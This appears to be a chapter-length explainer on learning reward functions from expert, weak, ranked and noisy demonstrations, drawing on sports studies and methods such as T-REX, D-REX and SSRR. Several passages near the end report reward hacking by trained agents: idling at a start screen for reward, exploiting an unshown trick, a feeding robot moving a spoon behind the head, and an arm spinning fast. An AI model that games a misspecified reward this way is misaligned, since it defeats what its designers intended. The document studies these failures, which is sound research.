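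All these demonstrations were successful, so they differed in style, not skill. To check the task reward, the experimenters altered the recordings so that the ball appeared not to have been returned, and the reward fell. This is easier than distinguishing good strokes from slightly worse ones, because the altered recordings showed outright failures. The robot also had no opponent, so the experiment doesn't test a reward for strategy.

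A machine can also discover its own strategy. *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play* (2018) used human games only to learn how the ball and the game behave, then trained its policy by self-play in a virtual environment. The stated aim was to let the policy find strategies that people had not demonstrated.

### Winning and losing teams in other sports

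Vohra and Gordon (2021) made a similar comparison with whole teams in *Markov Cricket*. In one-day cricket, each side bats for up to 300 balls and tries to score as many runs as possible before it loses ten wickets. Vohra and Gordon treated the winning teams as experts and the losing teams as non-experts, and inferred a linear reward for the side that bats first. They expected luck to average out over many matches.

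The inferred reward sensibly gives lost wickets a negative weight. Many of the other weights are less informative. Four of the five weights on the state of the game, and the weight on scoring two runs, equal 1, the highest value the algorithm allowed, so the limit determined their relative sizes. Vohra and Gordon note that the state weights might have been much larger without the limit.

They then computed the best policy for this reward, which in most situations was to hit a four. In 100 simulated matches, a side that used the policy when batting first won 82% of the time, compared with 50% when it followed the historical pattern of play. The table tennis study lacks a test like this, but the result is weak evidence that the strategy would win real matches, because the simulator makes attacking too easy. The simulator first determines whether a wicket falls, using a probability that depends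 on the state of the game and not on the shot. It determines the number of runs only if no wicket falls. A simulated team can therefore hit fours without any added risk of getting out, while a real batter who tries to hit a four risks being caught.

We can also infer a separate reward for each team and compare the weights, instead of subtracting one group's record from another's. Rahimian and Toka (2022), in *Inferring the Strategy of Offensive and Defensive Play in Soccer*, did this for the German Bundesliga. The highest-ranked teams had their largest weights on features known before the match, and the lowest-ranked teams put more weight on what happened during it. They read this as a difference between long-term and short-term planning, but it could also arise because weak teams fall behind more often and have to change their approach. Comparing teams only when the score and the time left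 were the same would help separate these explanations.

Other sports studies don't distinguish between strong and weak players when they infer the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020) treated all professional ice hockey as expert play, and used the inferred reward to value each action and rank the players. Goals are so rare that earlier rankings strongly favoured attackers. In their slides on the work, *Valuing Sports Actions and Players with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and Schulte report that defensive players took 32 of the top 50 places, whereas one earlier ranking had no defensive players in its top 50 and another had only one. They conclude that their ranking has no obvious bias towards either position. But teams normally have three forwards and two defenders on the ice, so 32 of 50 may mean that the ranking favours defenders.

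A reward can also measure resemblance to one player. In *Scouting By Reward*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of five professionals in the video game Counter-Strike 2, to help clubs find players with a similar style. Each model learns to distinguish the professional's actions from those of an artificial imitator, and gives a candidate a high reward for actions it classifies as the professional's. This is close to the reward for simply doing what the expert did, and it suits a club looking for someone who plays like its star.

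## What the comparison assumes about good and poor play

Any comparison between an expert and a weaker player needs a reason for preferring the expert's strokes. Muelling and colleagues assume that those strokes are preferable because they enable the player to win. If the difference between two records is to show what good play consists of, several other things must also be true:

- The players have the same aim.
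- They differ in which strokes they choose, not in how accurately they play them.
- The best choice is the same for players of any ability.
- The features include whatever makes one stroke better than another.
- Beating one particular opponent is a sign of general skill.

Real players probably violate all of these to some extent, but some violations do much more harm than others.

### Players with different aims

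Suppose smashes are fun to play but don't affect who wins the point. Beginners playing for fun smash 40% of the time, and the expert smashes 10%. The expert's average on this feature is 0.3 lower, so MMS gives smashes a negative weight, and a machine that optimised the reward would avoid them even though they do no harm.

The non-expert set in the table tennis study includes cooperative games, so the players' aims differ by design. Comparing the expert's competitive and cooperative games shows how he changes his play to win, while comparing him with a beginner who is also trying to win shows a difference in skill. The weights combine both differences, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

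The inequality w·(F(expert) − F(non-expert)) > 0 can hold even if the weaker players don't share the expert's aim. They only need to collect less of the expert's reward than the expert does. In the example, a reward for winning with no weight on smashes satisfies the inequality, as long as the expert wins more often. But MMS also makes each weight proportional to the size of the difference in that feature, even when the difference is only a matter of taste.

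A more ambitious solution is to model each person's taste. In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen and colleagues split the reward of demonstrator i into two parts:

Rᵢ = R(task) + αᵢ · R(personal, i)

All demonstrators share the task part, and αᵢ sets the relative weight of the personal part. Each part is a neural network. For each style of play, an artificial imitator learns to behave like the demonstrator, while the networks learn to give the demonstrator's actions a higher reward than the imitator's. A penalty keeps the personal rewards small, so the task part tends to capture whatever the demonstrators have in common.

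Chen and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, using artificial agents as demonstrators. In one, 20 agents balanced a pendulum on a cart in different ways, some leaning it to the left or right. In the other, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling. The correlation between the inferred and true task rewards was 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the robot. A standard method that assumed a single reward for all the demonstrators reached 0.51 and 0.89.

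The personal rewards were harder to recover. For the pendulum, their average correlation with the agents' true preferences was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when the standard method learned from each style separately. The reported p-value for this difference, 0.043, is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would double it.

The simulated tests also favoured the method, because Chen and colleagues trained the agents on a task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. The method assumes this same additive structure, but people's tastes and goals may not combine in this way.

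The split between the task reward and personal rewards is also partly arbitrary, because we can add any amount to the task reward and subtract it from everyone's personal reward without changing the totals. The penalty on personal rewards settles the split by placing the task reward somewhere in the middle of the demonstrators' rewards. If all of them happen to like the backhand corner, that preference becomes part of the task reward.

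Chen and colleagues assume that every demonstrator is nearly optimal, so their method distinguishes between styles of good play but doesn't separate good play from poor play. They suggest that later work might use the personal part of the reward to capture a demonstrator's mistakes as well. A beginner who avoids the wide corner would then have a personal reward that penalises that corner. This could predict the beginner's shots well, but a coach would still need to know whether the beginner dislikes the corner or can't hit it.

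### Good choices, badly executed

Muelling and colleagues define an action partly by where the player wants the ball to bounce, but their recordings only show where it actually bounced. An expert's ball probably lands close to the intended spot, but a beginner's may land far from it.

Naive 2, whose strokes scored almost as well as the expert's, may have chosen well but executed badly. Muelling and colleagues describe Skilled 1 as nearly the opposite, a player who returned the ball reliably but chose his strokes less effectively in a game without spin. A game's result depends on both choice and execution, so labeling players by result puts these two in the same group.

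Including a player like Naive 2 among the non-experts does little harm if their choices match the expert's on every feature. Suppose five non-experts each differ from the expert by (0.3, 0.15) on distance and speed, and a sixth doesn't differ at all. The average difference falls to (0.25, 0.125), but distance still counts twice as much as speed. If the sixth player instead matches the expert on speed but differs by 0.3 on distance, the average is (0.3, 0.125), and distance counts 2.4 times as much as speed. The comparison then gives speed less weight because one non-expert handled speed as well as the expert did.

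Poor aim can also reverse a weight. Suppose an expert and a beginner both aim 0.2 metres to the right of the opponent. The expert always hits the target, while the beginner misses by half a metre, equally often to the right and to the left, so the beginner's shots land either 0.7 metres to the right of the opponent or 0.3 metres to the left. The beginner's average distance from the opponent is 0.5 metres, compared with the expert's 0.2. From this comparison, one would conclude that good players keep the ball close to the opponent, although both players had the same target.

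To avoid this, we need to estimate where each player was aiming. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, separate a player's decisions from the accuracy of the movement. In their model, the player chooses a target t with a probability proportional to

exp(λ · V(t, σ))

and the ball or dart then lands at t plus a random error. The number σ describes the size of the error, and V(t, σ) is the average reward for aiming at t with that error. A higher λ means better decisions. The method searches for values of λ and σ that make the observed throws likely, and allows both to change over time, for example as the player gets tired. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald also applied it to pitchers in Major League Baseball.

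However, this model requires a known reward to determine which targets are sensible. In darts, the board provides that reward, but in table tennis we are trying to infer it. Winning the point could serve as a rough substitute. Players could instead name a target before each stroke, which would work in a practice drill but in a match would tell the opponent where the ball was going.

### When the best shot depends on ability

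Knowing where players aim isn't enough if the best target is different for each of them. Suppose there are two possible shots, with these chances of winning the point:

| | Bold shot | Safe shot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 50% |
| Novice | 30% | 50% |

Both players want to win, and each chooses the right shot for their own accuracy. The expert plays the bold shot and the novice plays the safe one. If a boldness feature equals 1 for the bold shot and 0 for the safe one, the expert averages 1 and the novice 0, so comparing them produces a reward for boldness. A robot with the novice's accuracy that follows this reward will play the bold shot every time, and its chance of winning the point will be 30% instead of the 50% it would have with the safe shot.

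More rallies wouldn't correct this, and neither would closer matching of states, because the two players really do choose differently in the same position. Adding a feature for winning the point may not help either. The expert wins 80% of the points and the novice 50%, so MMS would give boldness a weight of 1 and winning a weight of 0.3. For the robot, the two shots are then worth:

bold: 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.09

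safe: 1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The robot still plays the bold shot. It would switch to the safe one only if winning had more than five times the weight of boldness.

Darts is a real example, because the board offers every player the same rewards. The treble 20 is worth the most, but it lies between the low-scoring 5 and 1. In *A Statistician Plays Darts*, Tibshirani, Price and Taylor found that the best target depends on the player's accuracy. According to The Conversation, Tibshirani recommends the treble 20 for players accurate to within 5 millimetres, and the treble 19 for those accurate to within 25. Players accurate only to 60 millimetres should aim a little below and to the left of the centre. A poor player who aims at the treble 20 averages 10.2 points per throw, less than the 12.8 from throwing at random.

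But weaker players don't always adjust their aim to their ability. Tibshirani and colleagues note that most players aim for the treble 20 regardless of skill. Comparing targets would then show no difference between the expert and the weaker players, even though the expert has chosen a good target and many of the others have not.

The comparison's weights describe good strategy for a player of expert ability, which is enough for someone who only wants to understand the expert. They are less helpful to a coach or an engineer. In the example, the advice to play the bold shot is right for anyone who wins the point with it more than half the time, but the weight on boldness doesn't include that threshold. Muelling and colleagues mention a related problem in a footnote, which is that the reward could include penalties specific to the player that might be hard to transfer to a machine. Stretching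 for a wide ball, for example, may be tiring for a person and easy for a robot.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald point out that a player's errors can be treated as part of the transition probabilities, so that each player faces a different MDP in the same game. This makes the bold-shot problem a case of transferring a reward from one environment to another. Consider two possible rewards:

- Reward A gives 1 for winning the point and 0 for losing it.
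- Reward B gives 0.8 for playing the bold shot and 0.5 for playing the safe one, whatever happens next.

For the expert, the bold shot is worth 0.8 on average and the safe shot 0.5 under both rewards, so we can't tell from the expert's choices which reward is correct. For the novice, the safe shot is also worth 0.5 under both rewards, but the bold shot is worth 0.3 under reward A and 0.8 under reward B. The safe shot is therefore better for the novice under reward A, and the bold shot is better under reward B.

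Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this ambiguity affects all the standard models of behaviour. Even a tiny difference in transition probabilities between the environment where we learn the reward and the one where we use it can produce the largest possible error on their scale, so the learned reward is not guaranteed to lead to good behaviour. This is a worst-case result for unrestricted rewards, and a good choice of features can avoid some of the problem.

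In the example, we could leave out boldness and reward only the result of the point. The robot would then compare the shots using its own accuracy, and correctly choose the 50% shot over the 30% one. But it would have to model its accuracy and the opponent's response, which Muelling and colleagues wanted to avoid.

We could also compare the expert only with players of similar accuracy, so that differences between their records would be more likely to reflect their choices. Skilled 1 is the best candidate in the table tennis study because he and the expert had both trained in clubs for years. But he is only one player, and the two may not have been equally accurate despite their similar training.

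### Missing measurements and a single opponent

An expert can also gain an advantage that the features don't measure. A player who hits the ball early gives the opponent less time to react, but none of the twenty features in the table tennis study records when the player hit the ball. Two players who differ only in this receive the same reward, even though one wins more points.

Looking at how Naive 2's lost rallies ended would help show whether poor execution or a missing feature caused the mismatch between scores and results. If Naive 2 mostly hit the ball into the net or off the table, poor execution is more likely. If the opponent mostly won with good shots, the features are probably missing something that made Naive 2's strokes easier to attack. A neural network could learn more features from the recordings, but some of them may be misleading.

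The expert label also depends on the opponent and the conditions of play. Skilled 1 had more years of experience than anyone else in the study. Muelling and colleagues suggest that he chose his strokes less effectively because he couldn't use spin. If so, he might have won with ordinary rackets, and the comparison would then have used his strokes as the model of good play.

Some players also have styles that work well against one opponent and badly against another. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If we treat each winner as the better player and give each player one set of feature totals, the weights must satisfy:

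w·(F(A) − F(B)) > 0

w·(F(B) − F(C)) > 0

w·(F(C) − F(A)) > 0

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. No reward that gives each player a single score can explain these results. A study in which everyone faces the same opponent can't detect the problem, because it never compares the participants directly.

The simplest solution is to label players by their results against many opponents. If that isn't possible, the inferred reward can still be useful as a description of what works against one opponent. That would be enough to prepare for a match against that opponent, but not to write a general guide to table tennis.

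### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Most of these solutions need information that the recordings don't contain, such as a player's intended target or results against other opponents. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some outside information is unavoidable. They represent a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. We observe only the policy π that results:

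p(R) = π

For any reward and any policy π, there is a planner that turns the reward into π. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. So even if we know exactly what a person would do in every situation, we can't rule out any reward without assuming something about how the person plans. A player who keeps hitting the ball to the middle may prefer the middle, may want to hit the corner but lack the confidence, or may even want to lose but be bad at losing.

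This ambiguity can be harmful when a machine acts on a person's behalf. Whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a suitable planner can fit the behaviour in all of them.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Suppose a planner p and a reward R correctly describe a player, including every bias. We can negate the reward and reverse the planner, so that the new planner does with −R exactly what p did with R. This describes a player who wants to lose and is as bad at losing as the real player is good at winning. It predicts the same strokes and is hardly more complicated than the true explanation, since it only adds two minus signs.

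In their other argument about simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account is probably longer than some useless ones, mainly because human biases are complicated and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating biases from goals. But a complicated account can still be the shortest explanation of complicated behaviour. The problem of the reversed player remains even if the conjecture is false.

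A "better than" label rules out the reversed player. An expert who scores higher than a beginner under R scores lower under −R, which contradicts the label. Of the three simple explanations described earlier, the label leaves only the reward for doing exactly what the expert did.

The label also doesn't rule out any other reward that ranks the expert above the beginner. For any such reward, one planner would produce the expert's strokes and another would produce the beginner's. Only more comparisons, the choice of features or assumptions about how people plan can narrow the rewards further.

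Labelling a player as the expert is a value judgement that comes from outside the recordings. The recordings show who won each rally, but not that winning makes play good. In a cooperative game where players try to keep the rally going, hitting a winner is a failure. A coach who wanted children to enjoy long rallies might label a different player as the expert. In a simple comparison of average totals, swapping the labels would reverse the sign of every weight, even though the recordings would be the same.

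Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions, and connect them to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must share many of these assumptions. Judging who is better at table tennis is easy, because the rules define winning. It is harder to say whether the better driver is the one who arrives sooner or the one who leaves more room.

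### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Many IRL methods resolve the ambiguity by assuming a particular planner, but no simple planner describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in this assumption are harmless. If we assume that a person is optimal, no error is harmless in general. The Boltzmann model assumes that a person chooses better actions exponentially more often. Rewards inferred with this model still rank all policies correctly if we are wrong about how random the person is, but not if we are wrong about anything else.

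The requirements are looser if we only need the best policy. The Boltzmann model can then handle any player who takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. This excludes a player who knows that the wide corner is better but usually plays to the middle. Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models can't tolerate wrong transition probabilities in general. We make this kind of error if we assume that the novice can play the bold shot as well as the expert.

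A "better than" comparison has the advantage of not requiring a model of how either player makes decisions. It is valid as long as the expert scores higher, whether the weaker player is careless, timid or trying to do something else. But it provides less information about the reward than a correct model of behaviour would.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study what happens when a robot misjudges what a person is able to do. For example, a person might use a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, but the controls are so difficult that even their best attempt spills 75% of it. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, including ones that spill less, it will conclude that the spilling was deliberate.

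Jonnavittula and Losey compare the person's attempt only with similar or simpler movements, such as versions of it with added errors. Most of these spill even more, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. They prove that, for a perfectly rational person, overestimating the available options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating them at worst prevents it from learning anything. Their simulations and user study also support erring on the side of underestimation.

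*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines several kinds of mistake a robot can make about a person's options and finds that some do much more harm than others. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing the cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers the expensive one. In the most extreme cases, the robot's inference moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

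The same reasoning applies to the novice's safe shot. If we think the novice could have won 80% of points with the bold shot, playing safe suggests a dislike of bold shots or of winning. But if we think the novice could only play the safe shot, we learn nothing about the reward from that choice.

Jonnavittula and Losey also explain why a person who is trying to succeed rarely shows the worse options. In their example, the person can tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and nearly always tilts it. Even 50 demonstrations have at most a 29% chance of including one in which the person turns the cup over. Records of less skilled people can supply such examples much sooner, although those people may have different options.

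Weaker players may also be improving while we record them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. They first consider a learner whose average loss relative to the best possible play shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well as the learner by repeating the learner's most recent action in each state. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how good every action is, because a learner can settle on the best action without showing how much worse the others would have been.

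The second kind of learner chooses according to the Boltzmann model, using estimates of the actions' values that gradually become correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the values from how often this learner takes each action, because the early mistakes matter less over time. The result depends on the learner continuing to make worse mistakes less often than milder ones. A beginner with a fixed bad habit doesn't meet this condition, however many strokes we record.

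Some errors by the expert are also manageable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but whose behaviour in every environment fits the same reward, close to the true one. The reward learned from this expert transfers about as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual error due to limited data. An expert who is more random or less random than the method assumes also fits this description, within limits, because changing the level of randomness has the same effect as rescaling the reward. But a player who loses confidence only against strong opponents may not fit it, because the same reward may not explain the player's choices against both weak and strong opponents.

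## Ranking many attempts instead of naming an expert

Ranking all the attempts gives many more comparisons than labeling one as expert, and none of the attempts has to be good. A full ranking of twelve attempts gives 66 comparisons, while labeling one as expert gives 11.

In 2019, Brown and colleagues built on this idea with Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), a method for extrapolating beyond suboptimal demonstrations. Earlier ranking methods used rewards that were linear in hand-picked features. T-REX instead trains a neural network on raw states, such as the images on a game's screen.

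### Learning a reward from ranked pairs

The network takes a state and returns a reward. A trajectory's score S is the sum of the rewards of its states. T-REX turns two scores into a probability that trajectory B is better than trajectory A:

P = exp(S_B) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B))

If the ranking places B higher, the loss for the pair is −ln P, and training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all pairs.

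Suppose trajectory B is better than trajectory A, but the untrained network scores B at 2 and A at 3. Then P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − P = 0.73 as B's score rises, and at the same rate as A's score falls. Training therefore raises the reward of states more common in B and lowers the reward of states more common in A. Once the scores are 4 for B and 1 for A, P is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training.

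If the reward were linear, each pair would move the weights in the direction

(1 − P) · (F(B) − F(A))

This is the same difference in feature totals as before, but it gets less weight once the scores are far apart in the right order. MMS weights every difference equally, however well the current reward already explains it.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest learned reward, which can outperform every recording. For example, if faster robots always rank higher, the network can learn to reward speed, and the new policy can run faster than any recorded robot. This works only if the trend continues beyond the recordings. In the earlier table tennis example, landing the ball farther from the opponent helped only until the shots began to miss the table.

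### Which parts of two trajectories T-REX compares

A dozen trajectories are too few to train a neural network, so T-REX cuts them into many short clips and gives each clip the rank of its trajectory. Some of these ranks are wrong because a good game can include a few seconds of bad play.

T-REX compares two players without first matching similar states. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues paired 50-step clips from random points in the two trajectories. For Atari games, they also required the clip from the better game to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. They found that this worked better than random pairing. They suggest that it helps because it avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a poor one, and because it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

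This rule is the closest T-REX comes to matching states, but it has almost the opposite effect, because it usually gives the better player the later position. If two games are equally long and all permitted starting times are equally likely, the worse clip starts halfway through on average and the better clip starts three quarters of the way through.

A reward equal to the time elapsed would therefore order every pair correctly, apart from ties, even if the games had been ranked at random. The network can't measure elapsed time directly because its input is only four frames at a time, but many games show signs of progress on screen. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the learned reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks. Having few bricks left suggests both a late stage and good play, so the rule probably does little harm there. It could do more harm in a game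 where time can pass without the player making progress.

Comparing clips of equal length also leaves the zero point of the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward of every state would raise both clips' scores equally and leave P unchanged. But it would affect an agent that can make the game longer or shorter, because each extra moment would add 5 more to its total reward. In the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a function that made it positive everywhere, so the agent always received some reward for staying in the game.

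### What T-REX achieved in 2019

Brown and colleagues ranked twelve demonstrations per Atari game by their true scores. The demonstrations came from artificial agents at various stages of training, and the researchers hid the score and the number of lives from the network. The table gives the best of three training runs for each game. Its last column comes from their later work on automatic rankings, where they ran the same learning algorithm with a constant reward of 1 at every time step.

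| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The constant reward, which contains no information from the ranking, also did so in five of the seven games where we can compare the two, so beating these demonstrations is a fairly easy test. T-REX outscored the constant reward in six of those seven games, which is stronger evidence. The difference is clearest in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can stay in the game indefinitely by doing nothing.

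In Pong, the learned reward was highest for long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, it predicted the true scores poorly. The high result there came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration had shown. T-REX scored zero in Hero, a maze game with several objectives, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the game's complexity and to poor extrapolation.

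The results with simulated robots also varied. T-REX was given the nine worst demonstrations of a running robot called HalfCheetah. The best of these covered a distance of 12.5, and the policy T-REX produced covered 46.9. With a four-legged robot called Ant, T-REX's policy covered only 7.3, while the best demonstration in the larger set covered 54.6.

Brown and colleagues also tested less reliable rankings. They swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. They then asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices were right for 59% to 88% of the pairs across the games, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where only 63% of the choices were right. But the constant reward did better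 than T-REX in Beam Rider, so the workers' choices may have contributed little to the success there.

Finally, they ranked the robot demonstrations by when the agent had produced them during training, assuming that later attempts were better. On most tasks, the results were similar to those from the true ranking, which suggested that T-REX might not need a judge to rank the demonstrations.

### Rankings made by adding noise

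D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced later in 2019, creates its own ranking from unranked demonstrations. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then runs this policy with increasing amounts of noise, replacing a proportion ε of its actions with random ones, and ranks trajectories with less noise higher. Finally, it uses T-REX to learn a reward function from this ranking.

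The ranking depends on two assumptions: the copied policy must be clearly better than random play, and more noise must make it worse on average. To support the second, Brown and colleagues calculate how often the noisy policy makes a mistake. If the copied policy chooses the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, the probability of a mistake is about

1 − β(1 − ε)

With β = 0.6, the policy makes mistakes 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time at ε = 0.5 and nearly always at ε = 1. This calculation counts mistakes but ignores how serious they are.

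Even when noise does lower performance, D-REX can learn the wrong reward from a demonstrator's habits. The player in the earlier example plays to the middle 70% of the time, although the wide corner wins more points. Choosing randomly between the two would send only 50% of the balls to the middle. Noise would also make the player miss more balls, so the noisier rallies would still be worse overall and the ranking would be correct. But balls to the middle would become rarer as the play got worse, so D-REX would tend to reward this consistent bad habit, even though it can correct random slips.

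D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. Early versions of the learned reward function often gave the agent a small reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings in which the player did nothing and ranking them last. This fix relied on a person knowing that doing nothing was bad, so the ranking was no longer fully automatic.

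Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not the distances between them. Suppose three trajectories have noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, and the scores of the first and last are fixed at 10 and 0. The loss is then lowest when the middle trajectory scores 5. With noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, the best score for the middle one is still 5, although 1% noise should hardly matter. A real network's scores can't be set independently, but the loss still favours equal spacing.

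Their alternative, SSRR, estimates how performance falls with noise. It starts with a standard IRL method that treats the demonstrations as good and returns a first reward and policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the first reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, and the other four letters set the curve's height, steepness and position. SSRR then trains a second reward so that each trajectory's total reward equals the curve's value at that trajectory's noise level. In ten simulated environments where Chen and colleagues knew the true reward, curves of this shape explained an average of 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption.

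SSRR also assumes that the first reward scores the noisy trajectories roughly correctly, although that reward is learned by treating weak demonstrations as good. To make this more likely, Chen and colleagues also trained the first reward on noisy behaviour. On three simulated robots, the final reward correlated with the true reward at 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. Much of the gain came from better noisy trajectories rather than the curve. On Hopper, giving D-REX the same trajectories raised its correlation from −0.02 to 0.88. On Ant, however, D-REX reached only 0.20 with those trajectories, compared with 0.97 for SSRR.

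Chen and colleagues also used SSRR to teach a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately weak demonstrations. Counting only successful strokes, the robot's returns were on average 32% faster than the demonstrator's, and the ball's downward acceleration, which rises with topspin, was 14% higher. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy from the standard IRL method.

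Random noise is a crude substitute for the mistakes of a weak demonstrator. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that its effect depends on whether it comes at a critical moment, and that it produces only some kinds of bad play. They therefore tried more systematic ways to make trajectories worse, and learned rewards at least as accurate as those from a leading earlier method. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

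### Inferring the reward from a learner's progress

Someone who is learning a task produces better and worse attempts without any artificial noise. T-REX can rank these attempts by date, but the changes in the learner's choices contain more information than the order alone. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) infers the reward from these changes. It assumes that the learner is pursuing a fixed reward and gets better at obtaining it while we watch.

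Their method also needs a model of how the learner improves. In their model, the learner works out the value Q₁(s, a) of taking each action once and then continuing with the old policy. The learner then switches to a new policy:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α)

The number α sets how random the new policy is, and Q₁ includes a bonus for randomness. Taking logarithms gives:

α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s, a) − (a number that depends only on s)

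How often the new policy takes each action therefore shows how much better one action was than another under the old policy. If we know both policies, α, γ and the transition probabilities, we can recover the reward from a single improvement, up to shaping, which doesn't change the best policy.

Jacq and colleagues confirmed this on a small grid. The learner's first policy was completely random and scored −19.7, and one improvement raised the score to 0.72. An observer recovered a reward from these two policies, and the best policy for that reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

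Real learners may improve more gradually than learners in the model do. Suppose a task consists of a single stroke, and as a player learns it, the share of balls hit to the wide corner instead of the middle rises from 10% to 30%. We would probably take this as a sign that the corner is better. But in the model, the player adopts the new preferences in one jump, so hitting 70% of balls to the middle means that the middle is worth α ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85α more than the corner. If the corner's share then rises to 50%, 70% and 90%, the four estimates of its advantage are −0.85α, 0, 0.85α and 2.20α. Their average is 0.55α, which has the right sign.

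Jacq and colleagues fit one reward to all the observed improvements. They tested this on learners that used four algorithms, with 1,000 recorded actions after each update. The observer did better than the learner with three of them. With the fourth, Q-learning, which updates its action values step by step, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

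*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), a follow-up to *Learning from a Learner*, models the learner as adjusting its policy in small steps towards higher reward. Under this model, a rise from 10% to 30% would count as evidence in favour of the corner. Neither paper's model suits a player who gets worse for a while, perhaps because they are tired or trying out a new grip.

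### A correct ranking from the wrong feature

A learned reward can rank every recorded trajectory correctly and still be wrong, because it may rely on a feature that merely accompanies success, a problem researchers call causal confusion. This may do no harm while we only use the reward to rank similar trajectories, but an agent that optimises the reward will try to maximise that feature, whether or not success comes with it.

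Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a simple case in a simulated robot that feeds a person. In the recordings, the spoon nearly always approaches the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. If we ignore the robot's other goals, the true reward is −|d|. But as long as d is never positive, −|d| and d are equal, so a reward of d orders every recorded pair correctly. A robot that optimises d will move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

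The learned reward encouraged the robot to do this. Tien and colleagues trained rewards with the same pairwise loss as T-REX on this task and two others. In one, a two-jointed arm called Reacher had to touch a target. In the other, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they created 324 trajectories by adding varying amounts of noise to a skilled policy, then used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs. The test pairs in the table came from 60 separate trajectories.

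| Task | Test pairs in the right order | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures. On Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4 on it. The first policy got its high score by spinning the arm very fast. In the recordings, speed and true reward were slightly correlated, so the learned reward had a small positive weight on speed. The spinning arm moved so much faster than any recorded one that the speed term dominated the total.

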